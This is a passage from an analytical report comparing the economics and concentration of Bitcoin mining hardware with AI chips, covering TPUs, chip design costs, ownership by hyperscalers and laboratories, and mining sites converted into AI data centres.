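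A Bitcoin ASIC has its hash function built into its circuits, whereas a TPU has only matrix multiplication built in. Software controls which matrices the TPU multiplies, in what order, and how the results are used. A program on the server translates each new model into TPU instructions the first time the model runs, so Google can support many new kinds of model by changing the software. Google needs this flexibility because researchers change their models constantly, while Bitcoin has used the same hash function since 2009. A chip built for a single model would soon become useless, as Monero ASICs did after each rule change.

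Programmability only helps customers if their own software runs on the chip. Many AI developers use PyTorch, a framework Meta created, but two popular programs for running models on TPUs relied on Google's framework, JAX. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported new versions of both programs that work directly with PyTorch, mostly without rewriting code.

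### How much better than a GPU

Google found that a server with its first TPU did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a server with Nvidia's K80, a GPU of the same period. By comparison, an early mining ASIC was 40 times as efficient as a GPU, even though it was made on a much older process.

Xie and colleagues also modelled both kinds of chip on the same 28 nm process. Their neural-network ASIC is an academic design, not the TPU:

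| | Bitcoin mining | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPU's power for one unit of speed | 419 W per GH/s | 865 W per trillion operations a second |
| ASIC's power for the same speed | 0.51 W | 7.7 W |
| ASIC's advantage in power | about 820 times | about 110 times |
| ASIC's advantage in total cost | 1,057 times | 199 times |

The figure of 199 is doubtful, because the paper puts the total cost of the neural-network GPUs below their purchase price. If the purchase price is right, the advantage would be at least 300 times, still much less than for mining. Neural networks need large amounts of data from memory, which limits the benefit of faster multipliers, whereas a mining chip needs almost no memory.

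GPU makers could also copy much of what made the TPU good. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, included dedicated circuits for matrix arithmetic. In a test that Xie and colleagues cite, training an image-recognition network to the same accuracy cost about half as much on a rented second-generation TPU as on rented V100s. Cloud companies set those prices, so the test measures customers' savings rather than the chips' efficiency.

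More recent price estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used for AI:

| | Google's TPU v7 | Nvidia's B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to produce | $4,600–5,500 | $5,700–7,300 |
| Price to a large buyer | about $12,000 | $33,000–42,000 |

Google's TPU and Nvidia's B200 have similar rated speeds and production costs, but Google pays about a third as much for a TPU as others pay for a B200. The B200's price includes some other server parts, though most of the difference is profit. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, keeps about 60% of the price after production costs, compared with 75–80% for Nvidia.

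A company can therefore save money with a custom AI chip that is technically no better than Nvidia's. Nvidia could remove much of that saving by cutting its prices. Price cuts couldn't have kept AMD's cards viable for mining, because the electricity to run them eventually cost far more than they earned.

### When a design pays

The break-even formula for mining ASICs works for AI chips too: divide the one-time design cost by the saving per chip. As an illustration, suppose the design costs $500 million and each chip saves $10,000 compared with a GPU. The company needs

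*$500 million ÷ $10,000 = 50,000 chips*

If the saving were $20,000 per chip, closer to the price gap above, the design would need only 25,000 chips to break even. If the design cost $2 billion and saved $10,000 per chip, it would need 200,000.

At $25,000 each, 50,000 GPUs cost $1.25 billion, far more than most companies could spend. But by the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with roughly the computing power of 20 million H100s, an Nvidia GPU released in 2022, according to Epoch AI. The break-even of 50,000 would be about 0.25% of that, whereas the first mining ASICs needed about 4% of Bitcoin's network. If design costs were the only barrier, many companies could design AI chips, provided they could sell them to others. A company that designs chips only for itself needs more than a billion dollars' worth of work for them.

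Google also has to keep paying for new designs. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (November 2026), Vahdat counted four new TPU systems in a single year. If each needed its own $500 million design, Google would have to make 200,000 chips a year to break even at the same saving per chip. Google can easily use that many, but a smaller company might not be able to.

Khazraee and colleagues worked out a more detailed method in 2017. They add up the costs of masks, engineers, design software, licensed circuits, packaging and fitting the chip into a server. They repeat this for each manufacturing process from 250 to 16 nm, add the cost of running the whole workload on the resulting chips, and pick the process with the lowest total.

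Masks can make up 90% of the design cost of a mining chip on an advanced process. Unlike a Bitcoin chip, a neural-network chip may also need licensed circuits to exchange data with memory and with other chips. At 16 nm, two of these circuits cost about $750,000 each to license.

The paper calls its rougher break-even test the two-for-two rule, because both of its thresholds are a factor of two. In the paper's example, YouTube spends $30 million a year converting videos, and a chip for the job costs $10 million to design. The computation costs three times as much as the design, which is above the first threshold, so the chip pays if it at least halves the cost of converting a video.

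The newest manufacturing process is often the wrong choice. Going from 40 to 28 nm raised the price of masks from $1.25 million to $2.25 million but cut the energy used per operation by only about 30%, and the silicon needed for a given speed became slightly more expensive. Most of the saving comes from replacing a general chip with a specialised one, which can be made on an older process. Xie and colleagues found that, across the four applications they studied, 16 nm was the best choice only for workloads costing an average of $6.4 billion.

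AI laboratories now spend more than that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). The 2017 threshold doesn't apply directly to today's processes, which cost far more to design for. But with budgets this large, the newest process is probably worth its cost for frontier AI, while companies with smaller and more stable workloads could do well with an older one, as Bitdeer hopes to in mining.

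Both papers model workloads of many independent jobs, such as requests from different users. They leave out computations that need many chips to work together, such as training a large model. Their method is therefore a better guide to inference chips than to training chips.

### Who makes custom AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on the maximum number of simple operations each can perform per second. By this measure, one TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion is approximate because real performance also depends on memory and software.

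| Chip | Designer | Manufacturer | Who can use it | Latest known volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Google, with Broadcom | TSMC | Google, its cloud customers and a few outside buyers | almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon's Annapurna Labs, with Marvell and Alchip | TSMC | Amazon and its cloud customers, mainly Anthropic | just over 1.4 million chips in February 2026 |
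| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Nvidia | TSMC | most buyers, subject to export rules | 7 million chips outside China by October 2025 |

Google designs the overall structure of a TPU. Broadcom turns it into a detailed layout and orders the chips from TSMC. Amazon bought Annapurna Labs and does more of the design itself, which helps explain why it pays only about $4,000 for a Trainium2. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, which sold for about $25,600 in 2025.

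Chip volumes are uncertain because companies rarely publish them. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut the figure to 1.4 million when Amazon disclosed the number. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the total computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, mainly because it changed its assumptions about how quickly Google switched to newer versions.

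Microsoft and Meta also have their own chips, Maia and MTIA, but Epoch AI says the two companies produce far fewer chips than Google or Amazon and leaves them out of its count. Meta spent $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, about a seventh of what Google spent on TPUs that year. OpenAI is working with Broadcom on a chip it plans to deploy by the end of 2026, so there is no volume to report yet.

Independent chip designers have found it harder to compete. They have no large workloads of their own to guarantee enough sales. Cerebras, which makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, has OpenAI as a customer. Groq designed a fast inference chip, then licensed its technology to Nvidia in December 2025.

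### Nvidia's share

TPUs made up about 20% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025, and Trainium2 made up about 5%. Nearly all the rest came from Nvidia, AMD and Chinese designers such as Huawei.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, and a Blackwell GPU has a rated speed of about 2.3 H100s. Together they come to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 55% of the total. The true share was probably well above that, because this count omits older GPUs, sales to China and the last two months of the year. It can't have been much above 75%, since TPUs and Trainium made up a quarter of the total.

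These limits put the HHI for chip designers between about 3,400 and 6,100. Chip design is highly concentrated, but less so than mining hardware, which scored about 6,950 in Cambridge's 2024 survey.

Nvidia's lead is much greater in revenue than in computing power. It earned $111 billion from AI computing products in the nine months to October 2025, while Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in all of 2025. Custom chips can therefore do a lot of the computing that Nvidia's chips would otherwise do, while adding little to the revenue of Nvidia's competitors. These figures predate most sales of TPUs to outside customers, which began in 2026.

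### One foundry, and scarce memory

Custom chips give buyers an alternative to Nvidia but not to TSMC, which manufactures TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's AI GPUs. If TSMC stopped production, supplies of all three would run out. It can also refuse to make chips for a single designer, as it did with Sophgo.

A finished processor can't be used until it is connected to memory. TSMC does this with a packaging process called CoWoS, which places the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so that data can move quickly between them. Analysts sometimes estimate a chip's future sales from the amount of CoWoS capacity TSMC has set aside for it. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used this method to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for the year.

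SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI puts its price at $10–20 per gigabyte, so the 141 gigabytes in Nvidia's H200 would cost about $1,400 to $2,800. Bitmain had to compete for TSMC's wafers, but it didn't need advanced packaging or expensive memory. An AI chip designer needs all three, and a shortage of any one limits how many chips it can sell.

When these supplies are short, making one more TPU may mean making one fewer GPU. Custom chips then change who gets the available capacity more than they increase the total. Over several years, however, large orders can persuade suppliers to expand. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its computing supply, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A company with less money or less certain demand would find it hard to commit so early.

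### A few owners, and even fewer laboratories

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI computing power. These five American companies, often called hyperscalers, run enormous data centres, and all except Meta rent out a large part of their computers. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

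Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rented abroad.

It would therefore take the three or four largest owners to reach half of all AI computing power, compared with the 55 to 60 largest miners for half of Bitcoin's at the end of 2020. Ownership is much more concentrated in AI even though Bitcoin uses the more specialised chip, so specialisation can't be the main reason for the difference.

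By a rough calculation, custom chips account for at most about nine percentage points of the five companies' 71% share. The companies had about 14.2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. Without TPUs and Trainium2, they had about 9.3 million of 15.1 million, or 62%. That figure would have been higher if they had never designed chips, because they would presumably have bought more GPUs.

The five companies were already the largest buyers of ordinary GPUs. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's top four or five customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue. Google was the exception, since nearly four-fifths of its computing power came from TPUs.

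The laboratories that develop the most capable models often own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American laboratories used in December 2025:

| Laboratory | Computing power used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
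| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

Together, these five laboratories used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, around 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating at the time. That estimate allows for the few months it takes to install new chips. Cloud customers and other services, such as the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, use much of the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), DeepMind has only part of Google's chips because Google rents many of them out or needs them for other products.

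The five hyperscalers hold most of the world's AI chips, but an inspector who visited them might not be able to tell which laboratory was using the chips or for what. The laboratories have that information, but two of the three largest depend on other companies to keep the machines running.

### Custom chips for outside customers

Custom chips could make the market less concentrated by giving buyers more alternatives to Nvidia. They could also strengthen the largest companies, since few others can afford to design chips. For years TPUs fitted the second description, because outsiders could use them only by renting them in Google's cloud. In 2026 Google and Broadcom began to supply them more widely:

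- Meta now uses TPUs in its own data centres to run AI models for its products.
- Oracle is buying TPUs and plans to rent them out from 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*. It will be the first large cloud company apart from Google to offer them.
- OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, though the terms are unknown. Parekh takes this from a report by The Information, and notes that OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead the work of adapting its models to TPUs.
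- Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to use 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. It had already planned to add up to a million TPUs during 2026.

Nvidia does face more competition as a result. OpenAI is still looking for other suppliers, though Huang says it had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia's servers by 2030. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, so it can bargain with several companies at once. But UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes agreements worth up to $120.5 billion for Anthropic to use Nvidia GPUs owned by SpaceX.

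These suppliers are less independent of one another than they look. Broadcom works on Google's TPU, Meta's chip and OpenAI's chip. A company that switches from TPUs to a chip of its own designed with Broadcom still depends on Broadcom, and probably still waits for TSMC to make its chips.

The deals have done much less to broaden ownership. Meta and Oracle were already among the five largest owners of AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the largest users. Smaller companies can rent TPUs by the hour, and a few newer cloud companies such as Fluidstack run them too, but none of the known large deals supplied custom chips to a small laboratory.

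The sums involved help explain why. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems supplied through Broadcom. Parekh's total of about $400 billion in TPU commitments includes spending that Anthropic only expects to make and a Google Cloud contract that may cover other services. Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments vary even more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lowest. Tom's Hardware calculates that the contracts total about $800 billion, and an updated prospectus gives $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

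Anthropic can't pay for all of this from its current income, so its suppliers are helping to finance it. This reverses the arrangement in early Bitcoin mining, where customers financed the chip maker. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, which are debt that Broadcom may later convert into shares. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash.

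A separate $63 billion deal will create a new company to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Several banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing it. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom will cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion.

The deal will add a new chip owner, but that company won't decide what the chips compute. Counting legal owners would therefore make control look more dispersed than it is.

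Broadcom's guarantee also reflects a disadvantage of specialised chips. An analyst at KBRA, a credit-rating agency, told Fortune that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer customers can use them. A lender that has to take back TPUs must find a company whose software works on them, while it could offer GPUs to almost any AI company. Better support for PyTorch should make TPU customers easier to find, but for now a small company would probably struggle to get similar financing without a supplier's guarantee.

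Anthropic is also trying to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other firms will provide buildings, power and maintenance, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment itself. It will still be tied to the large clouds for years. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money as the clouds deliver the capacity, even if it doesn't use that capacity, whereas a Bitcoin miner has no such obligation to a pool.

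## Bitcoin mining sites turned into AI data centres

AI companies need sites with large grid connections. Since 2024, several of the largest listed mining companies have leased their sites to AI companies or started running AI chips there themselves. Mining ASICs can't run neural networks, so converting a site means removing the mining machines, but the land, grid connection and power contract can be kept.

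### What keeps its value

CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miner Core Scientific Shares Spike* (2024), which reported an early deal, explained that miners already had sites with enough power, which are expensive and slow to secure. The mining machines were worth much less to an AI company than the sites. Core Scientific, a large American miner, had ordered about 15 EH/s of new 3 nm machines from Block. In the second quarter of 2026 it paid $41.9 million to cancel the order, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*. The investment company CoinShares called these machines the most efficient mining hardware ever produced, but Core Scientific had no use for them because it was about to stop mining.

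Most of a mining site's infrastructure also has to be rebuilt. Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, reports CoinShares' estimates that infrastructure costs $0.7–1 million per megawatt for mining and $8–15 million per megawatt for AI. Even if a company could reuse everything except the machines, it would save only about 5–13% of the cost of an AI data centre's infrastructure. Mining farms can be cheap partly because they can switch off when power runs short, whereas AI customers need power almost continuously. AI servers also need more power for the space they take up than older data centres can usually supply.

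A power contract can become a burden while a site is being converted. By mid-2026 Core Scientific was mining at a loss, and its managers said they kept the remaining machines on only to offset the cost of power the company had already committed to buy.

### Core Scientific's two tenants

Core Scientific leases out space and power, and its tenants bring the chips. Its first tenant was CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. CoreWeave started with 16 MW in Austin in 2024, according to StatementDog's *Core Scientific Inc (CORZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of a call with investors. By February 2025 it had leased about 590 MW at six sites, in contracts that Core Scientific valued at $10.2 billion over 12 years. The 590 MW covers only the computers, not their cooling.

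At first, CoreWeave paid for much of the rebuilding. In August 2024 it agreed to pay the full cost of preparing another 112 MW. For the last 70 MW, at Denton, Texas, Core Scientific agreed to pay $1.5 million per megawatt and CoreWeave agreed to pay the rest.

The second tenant is the chip designer AMD, which in July 2026 leased about 530 MW at five sites for 15 years. Core Scientific (2026) expects more than $14 billion from these leases. This time the company is raising the construction money itself, mostly through debt. It expects to spend $11–12 million per megawatt, or about $6 billion in total, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

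ServerNews' *AMD станет крупным клиентом Core Scientific* (2026) lists the five sites, which range from 32 MW at Auburn, Alabama, to 185 MW at Pecos, Texas. Some of this capacity was never used for mining. The 82 MW site at Muskogee, Oklahoma, was still in development in early 2025, when Core Scientific already intended it for AI.

Construction has been fast but expensive. Core Scientific was charging CoreWeave for 120 MW at the start of 2026 and 485 MW by the end of September. In the third quarter, it earned $215 million from hosting and spent $985 million on buildings, equipment and land (Core Scientific, 2026).

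Not every mine suits AI. In early 2025, Core Scientific planned to keep 400 MW of its 1,300 MW for mining, because it chose sites for AI by their distance from major cities and fibre lines. It now expects to stop mining by the end of 2026. When announcing their deal, Core Scientific and AMD said the remaining mining sites would be converted "as circumstances allow".

### IREN's own GPUs

IREN, an Australian company, buys Nvidia GPUs and rents out their computing power. It had more than 10,900 GPUs by early 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, its AI cloud earned about $200 million and its mining earned $28 million, according to The Block's *IREN's bitcoin mining revenue drops 58% as firm plans full exit* (2026). A year earlier, mining had earned $233 million.

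IREN's average hash rate fell from 45.3 to 8.8 EH/s over that year. The company expects to finish most of the conversion by the end of 2026 and to continue a little mining through 2027.

IREN's customers include Microsoft, Nvidia and 13 others. Because IREN owns the GPUs, it can charge for computing as well as space, but it also bears the loss if the chips become outdated or customers leave. It lost $263 million in the quarter despite higher revenue.

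A site can also mine bitcoin and host AI computing at the same time. TeraWulf, another American miner, had 102 MW of AI capacity earning revenue at its Lake Mariner site in August 2026, while mining continued there. AI leases brought in about 71% of TeraWulf's revenue in the second quarter, according to Capital.com's guide *Who are the largest bitcoin mining companies in 2026?* (2026).

### What a megawatt earns

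Miners call the daily income from one PH/s the *hash price*. A megawatt runs about 67 PH/s on machines that use 15 J/TH, so its yearly income is

*67 × hash price × 365*

The hash price was $40.24 on 1 October 2026, according to *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), a German market report. At that price, a megawatt of mining earns about $980,000 a year. Electricity at $45 per megawatt-hour costs $394,000, and other running costs at the Cambridge survey's median come to $92,000. That leaves about $490,000, close to CoinShares' estimate of $0.5 million.

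| Per megawatt | Mining | AI lease |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | $0.7–1 million | $8–15 million |
| Chips | about $1.8 million, paid by the miner | paid by the tenant |
| Revenue per year | about $1 million at the hash price of 1 October | about $1.6 million at Core Scientific |
| Profit per year, by CoinShares' estimate | about $0.5 million | about $1.5 million |

The figure for Core Scientific comes from its forecast of $1.8 billion in annual revenue once all 1.1 GW is in use. It expects to keep $1.6 billion of this after operating costs. The other $0.2 billion is less than half of what the electricity would cost at $45 per megawatt-hour, so the tenants presumably pay for most of their power separately.

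A new mine could recover its initial investment sooner than Core Scientific, but the miner also has to replace its machines. The mine costs roughly $2.7 million per megawatt with its machines, and $0.5 million a year would pay that back in five to six years. Core Scientific needs about eight years to recover $11.5 million at $1.4 million a year. If mining machines last four years, though, replacing them costs around $460,000 a year, almost all of the miner's profit. Core Scientific's tenants pay to replace their own chips.

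A company with a fixed amount of power also cares more about profit per megawatt than profit per dollar, provided it can borrow the extra money it needs. Long leases make borrowing easier because they provide a steady income, whereas income from mining varies with the hash price. By mid-November the hash price had dropped to $28–30, which would have cut the mine's profit to about $220,000 a year.

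### Why the hash rate fell

Bitcoin's difficulty gives a consistent measure of the hash rate. Multiplying each new difficulty by 2^32 and dividing by 600 seconds gives the average hash rate over the previous 2,016 blocks.

| Date of new difficulty | Difficulty | Average hash rate before it | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | 155.97 trillion | 1,116 EH/s | about $125,000 at the month's peak |
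| mid-June 2026 | 124.93 trillion | 894 EH/s | $58,400 at the end of June |
| 29 October 2026 | 148.36 trillion | 1,062 EH/s | about $78,000 on 2 November |
| 14 November 2026 | 134.82 trillion | 965 EH/s | – |
| 27 November 2026 | 145.09 trillion | 1,039 EH/s | about $58,100 on 25 November |

The first three difficulties come from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026), and the latest from BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). The seven-day average hashrate varies more. Gizmodo's *Bitcoin Miners Are Turning Off Their Rigs and Chasing AI Money* gives a peak of 1,151 EH/s on 18 October 2025, and the figure for early August 2026 was about 932 EH/s.

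Bitcoin's price explains the larger movements in the hash rate fairly well. The price roughly halved between October 2025 and June 2026, and the hash rate fell by a fifth. When the price partly recovered, the hash rate rose by 19%, even though IREN and Core Scientific were still converting sites. If conversions had caused most of the fall, the hash rate should not have recovered like this, because a mine that has become an AI data centre doesn't go back to mining when bitcoin's price rises.

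The November changes are harder to explain. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) notes that a change in difficulty isn't enough to tell which company, power cut or price move caused it. The hash rate then recovered in the second half of the month while bitcoin fell to about $55,000, its lowest price in more than two years.

Core Scientific is clearer evidence that AI can draw power away from mining without a fall in bitcoin's price. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, it cut its own mining from 20.4 to 16.3 EH/s to free power for AI, according to Blockspace's *Core Scientific releases Q3 2025 earnings, reports 45% boost to AI revenue* (2025). Core Scientific (2025) reported that the average price of bitcoin rose by 88% over the same period. The company's mining revenue per unit of hash rate also rose, by about 5%.

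Listed miners, which have signed most of the known AI deals, appear to have lost a larger share of their hash rate than other miners in the first half of 2026. TheEnergyMag estimates that the listed miners it analysed shed 56 EH/s, or 15% of their hash rate, while the whole network lost 10%. This implies that those listed miners started with about 373 EH/s. If the whole network started with about 1,000 EH/s, the other miners fell from 627 to 583 EH/s, or about 7%.

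If the listed miners had also cut their hashrate by 7%, they would have removed 26 EH/s instead of 56. The extra 30 EH/s, about 30% of the network's loss, is a rough estimate of how much of the loss was due to AI.

That estimate may be too low. Smaller and private miners probably suffer more when the price falls, according to Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Miners Hammered Again as Price Rout Squeezes Margins*, so without AI the listed companies might have cut less than 7%. The estimate would be too high if the listed companies sold many of their old machines to miners who kept them running. The two causes are also linked, because a low bitcoin price makes an AI lease more attractive.

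Bloomberg reports that the hash rate in November was 8% lower than a year earlier, the first annual decline since China's ban. It says the analysis company Glassnode attributes the decline to Bitcoin's price. IREN's cut of 36.5 EH/s equals about two-fifths of the decline, so conversions probably contributed more than Glassnode suggests.

### Bitdeer kept mining

Bitdeer kept expanding its mining while other miners left. It mined 281 bitcoins in the week to 20 November, according to *Bitcoin ağındaki işlem gücü kritik seviyede*, a Turkish news report. That is 8–9% of the new coins, up from a little over 7% in June. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026) contrasts Bitdeer, MARA and Riot with the companies that were giving up production.

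Bitdeer designs its own machines, which gives it a reason to keep mining that Core Scientific lacked. It is also exploring AI, but still says mining is central to its business. It sold all the coins it mined that week, so it still needed cash even as it expanded.

Some mining sites may also have few other uses. MARA has deployed small container sites of about 10 MW that can run on intermittent power. AI customers would have little interest in them, but miners can shut down their machines when the power is interrupted.

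### Who leases the sites

Conversions put AI chips in more places, but most of the capacity with a named tenant goes to a few companies:

| Site owner | Tenant or customer | Capacity | Contract | Who supplies the AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | 590 MW | $10.2 billion, 12 years | CoreWeave |
| Core Scientific | AMD, for its customers | about 530 MW | over $14 billion, 15 years | AMD's customers |
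| Hut 8 | Fluidstack | 245 MW | $7 billion, 15 years | Fluidstack or its customers |
| IREN | Microsoft, Nvidia and 13 others | not stated | not stated | IREN |

The table leaves out many deals. Hut 8 alone had 949 MW under contract for AI by August 2026, and TeraWulf had $12.8 billion of AI contracts. Fluidstack's lease is for a new use of a campus that was not clearly a former mine, so it is better evidence of who rents from mining companies than of who occupies old mining buildings.

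CoreWeave's 485 MW in use are spread over five campuses, but it controls the chips in all of them. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was also one of the main owners of the chips OpenAI used in December 2025. Some of the converted capacity may therefore serve OpenAI, which already used more computing power than any other AI laboratory.

IREN is a new owner of AI chips, so it broadens ownership a little. It has 15 customers, but how far it broadens use depends on how much of its capacity goes to Microsoft, which already owns far more chips.

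Reuters' *AMD signs deal with Core Scientific* (2026) describes the AMD lease as space where AMD's customers can install AI systems. That could help AMD compete with Nvidia, since buyers without electricity can't use its chips. AMD has reserved the right to lease another 1.9 GW, with most decisions due in 2027. If AMD offers the space to many small cloud companies, the old mines could support new owners of AI compute, but if one large laboratory takes most of it, they will mainly add to the capacity of a company that already has a great deal.

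## What the cases share and where AI differs from mining

Bitcoin mining and AI both depend on very few foundries, but they differ in chip design and machine ownership. In Bitcoin mining, a dominant chip designer supplies many machine owners. AI's chip market is somewhat less concentrated, while its machine ownership is much more concentrated.

The Bitcoin figures for chip designers and pools in the table below come from Cambridge Judge Business School's data for 2024. For foundries, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing on processes of 10 nm and below in 2020, and Samsung had the rest.

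| Layer | Largest party in Bitcoin | HHI | Largest party in AI | HHI | Whom a regulator could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | probably TSMC, share unknown | at least 5,000 if only TSMC and Samsung count | TSMC, about 90% of advanced contract chipmaking (2020) | 8,200 | TSMC, which can refuse a designer's orders |
| Chip designer | Bitmain, 82% | 6,950 | Nvidia, 55–75% | 3,400–6,100 | Bitmain in China; Nvidia, Google and Amazon in the US |
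| Machine owner | Bitdeer, 8–9% | at most 900 if nobody is larger | Google, about 25% | 1,150–1,700 | dozens of mining companies; five American companies for most AI chips |
| Pool or laboratory | Foundry, 35.8% | 1,990 | OpenAI, 28% of what the five largest American laboratories use | 2,200 | a few pools, whose members can leave; a few laboratories |
| Country | United States, 36.7% | 1,860 | United States, at least 71% by nationality of owner | at least 5,000 | the US government, above all for AI |

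Some of the AI figures are rough. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and the other four hyperscalers together have about 46%. If those four were equal, the HHI for owners would be about 1,150. If one of them were as large as Google and another had nearly all the rest, it would be about 1,700. The laboratory figure is calculated as if five companies were the whole field, which overstates how concentrated the field is. OpenAI's share was only about 11% when measured against all AI chips in operation.

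The two industries are most alike at the fourth layer, where someone decides what the machines compute. They differ most at the third, where Bitcoin has far more large owners than AI. We would expect Bitcoin to have fewer if specialised chips were the main cause of concentration at every layer.

Both industries also depend on one of the foundries' suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues note that these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear soon.

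### Where the concentration comes from

Specialised chips mainly explain Bitmain's position. The one-time design cost kept out fewer competitors than one might expect, since hobbyists could pay for the first mining ASICs and a smaller rival would have lost only a few percent of each machine's price. Bitmain's large prepayments to TSMC suggest that access to the foundry mattered more. Such access matters for any advanced chip, since Nvidia also competes for TSMC's capacity, but a chip with only one use is a bigger risk for the foundry.

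Cheap power and finance favour large owners whatever chips they use. Successful GPU miners had already moved into warehouses before ASICs arrived. The five hyperscalers would have owned most AI computing power even without custom chips. The converted mining sites are further evidence, because AI companies wanted the grid connections and had no use for the mining chips.

ASICs probably added to this advantage of scale by removing small miners' main cost advantage. A person who already owned a graphics card for games could mine without buying hardware, but anyone who wanted an ASIC had to buy one.

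Mining pools formed because Bitcoin pays miners in large rewards that a small miner almost never wins. The type of chip does not explain pooling. Pools appeared when people still mined on CPUs and GPUs, and in 2016 and 2017 Ethereum's pools were more concentrated than Bitcoin's, even though Ethereum's miners used graphics cards.

### How much data the machines exchange

A mining machine can work almost alone, but the chips that train a large model have to share their results. Suppose two distant sites train a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each site has a complete copy of the model and works on different data, a method called data parallelism. After every step, the sites exchange the changes they have made, so that both continue from the same model. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send

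*100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes = 1,600 gigabits*

If a step takes ten seconds and the exchange should take no longer, the connection must carry 160 gigabits a second. Over an ordinary 1-gigabit connection, each exchange would take 27 minutes and leave the chips idle more than 99% of the time.

If each machine in a 29,000-machine mining farm sends a 200-byte result every ten seconds, the whole farm sends less than 5 megabits a second, about 34,000 times less than the AI site.

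Links inside an AI site have to be faster still. A 100-billion-parameter model doesn't fit in the 141 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H200, so developers split each copy across several chips, which exchange intermediate results many times within a single step.

Large training runs push AI towards more concentration than there is in Bitcoin mining. The owner of one mining machine can contribute as much per chip as the owner of a huge farm, but someone with a single GPU can contribute very little to a large training run, so the work goes to companies that can put thousands of chips in one place.

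### Training across distant sites

Newer methods reduce this disadvantage by letting each site take many steps on its own before the sites combine their changes. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that such methods often cut the communication between copies by up to 500-fold. In the example, a 500-fold cut would reduce 160 gigabits a second to 0.32, which a good fibre connection can carry.

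Their paper distinguishes between two uses of these methods that people often confuse: distributed training, where one company coordinates several distant sites, and decentralised training, where many parties contribute chips and nobody is in charge.

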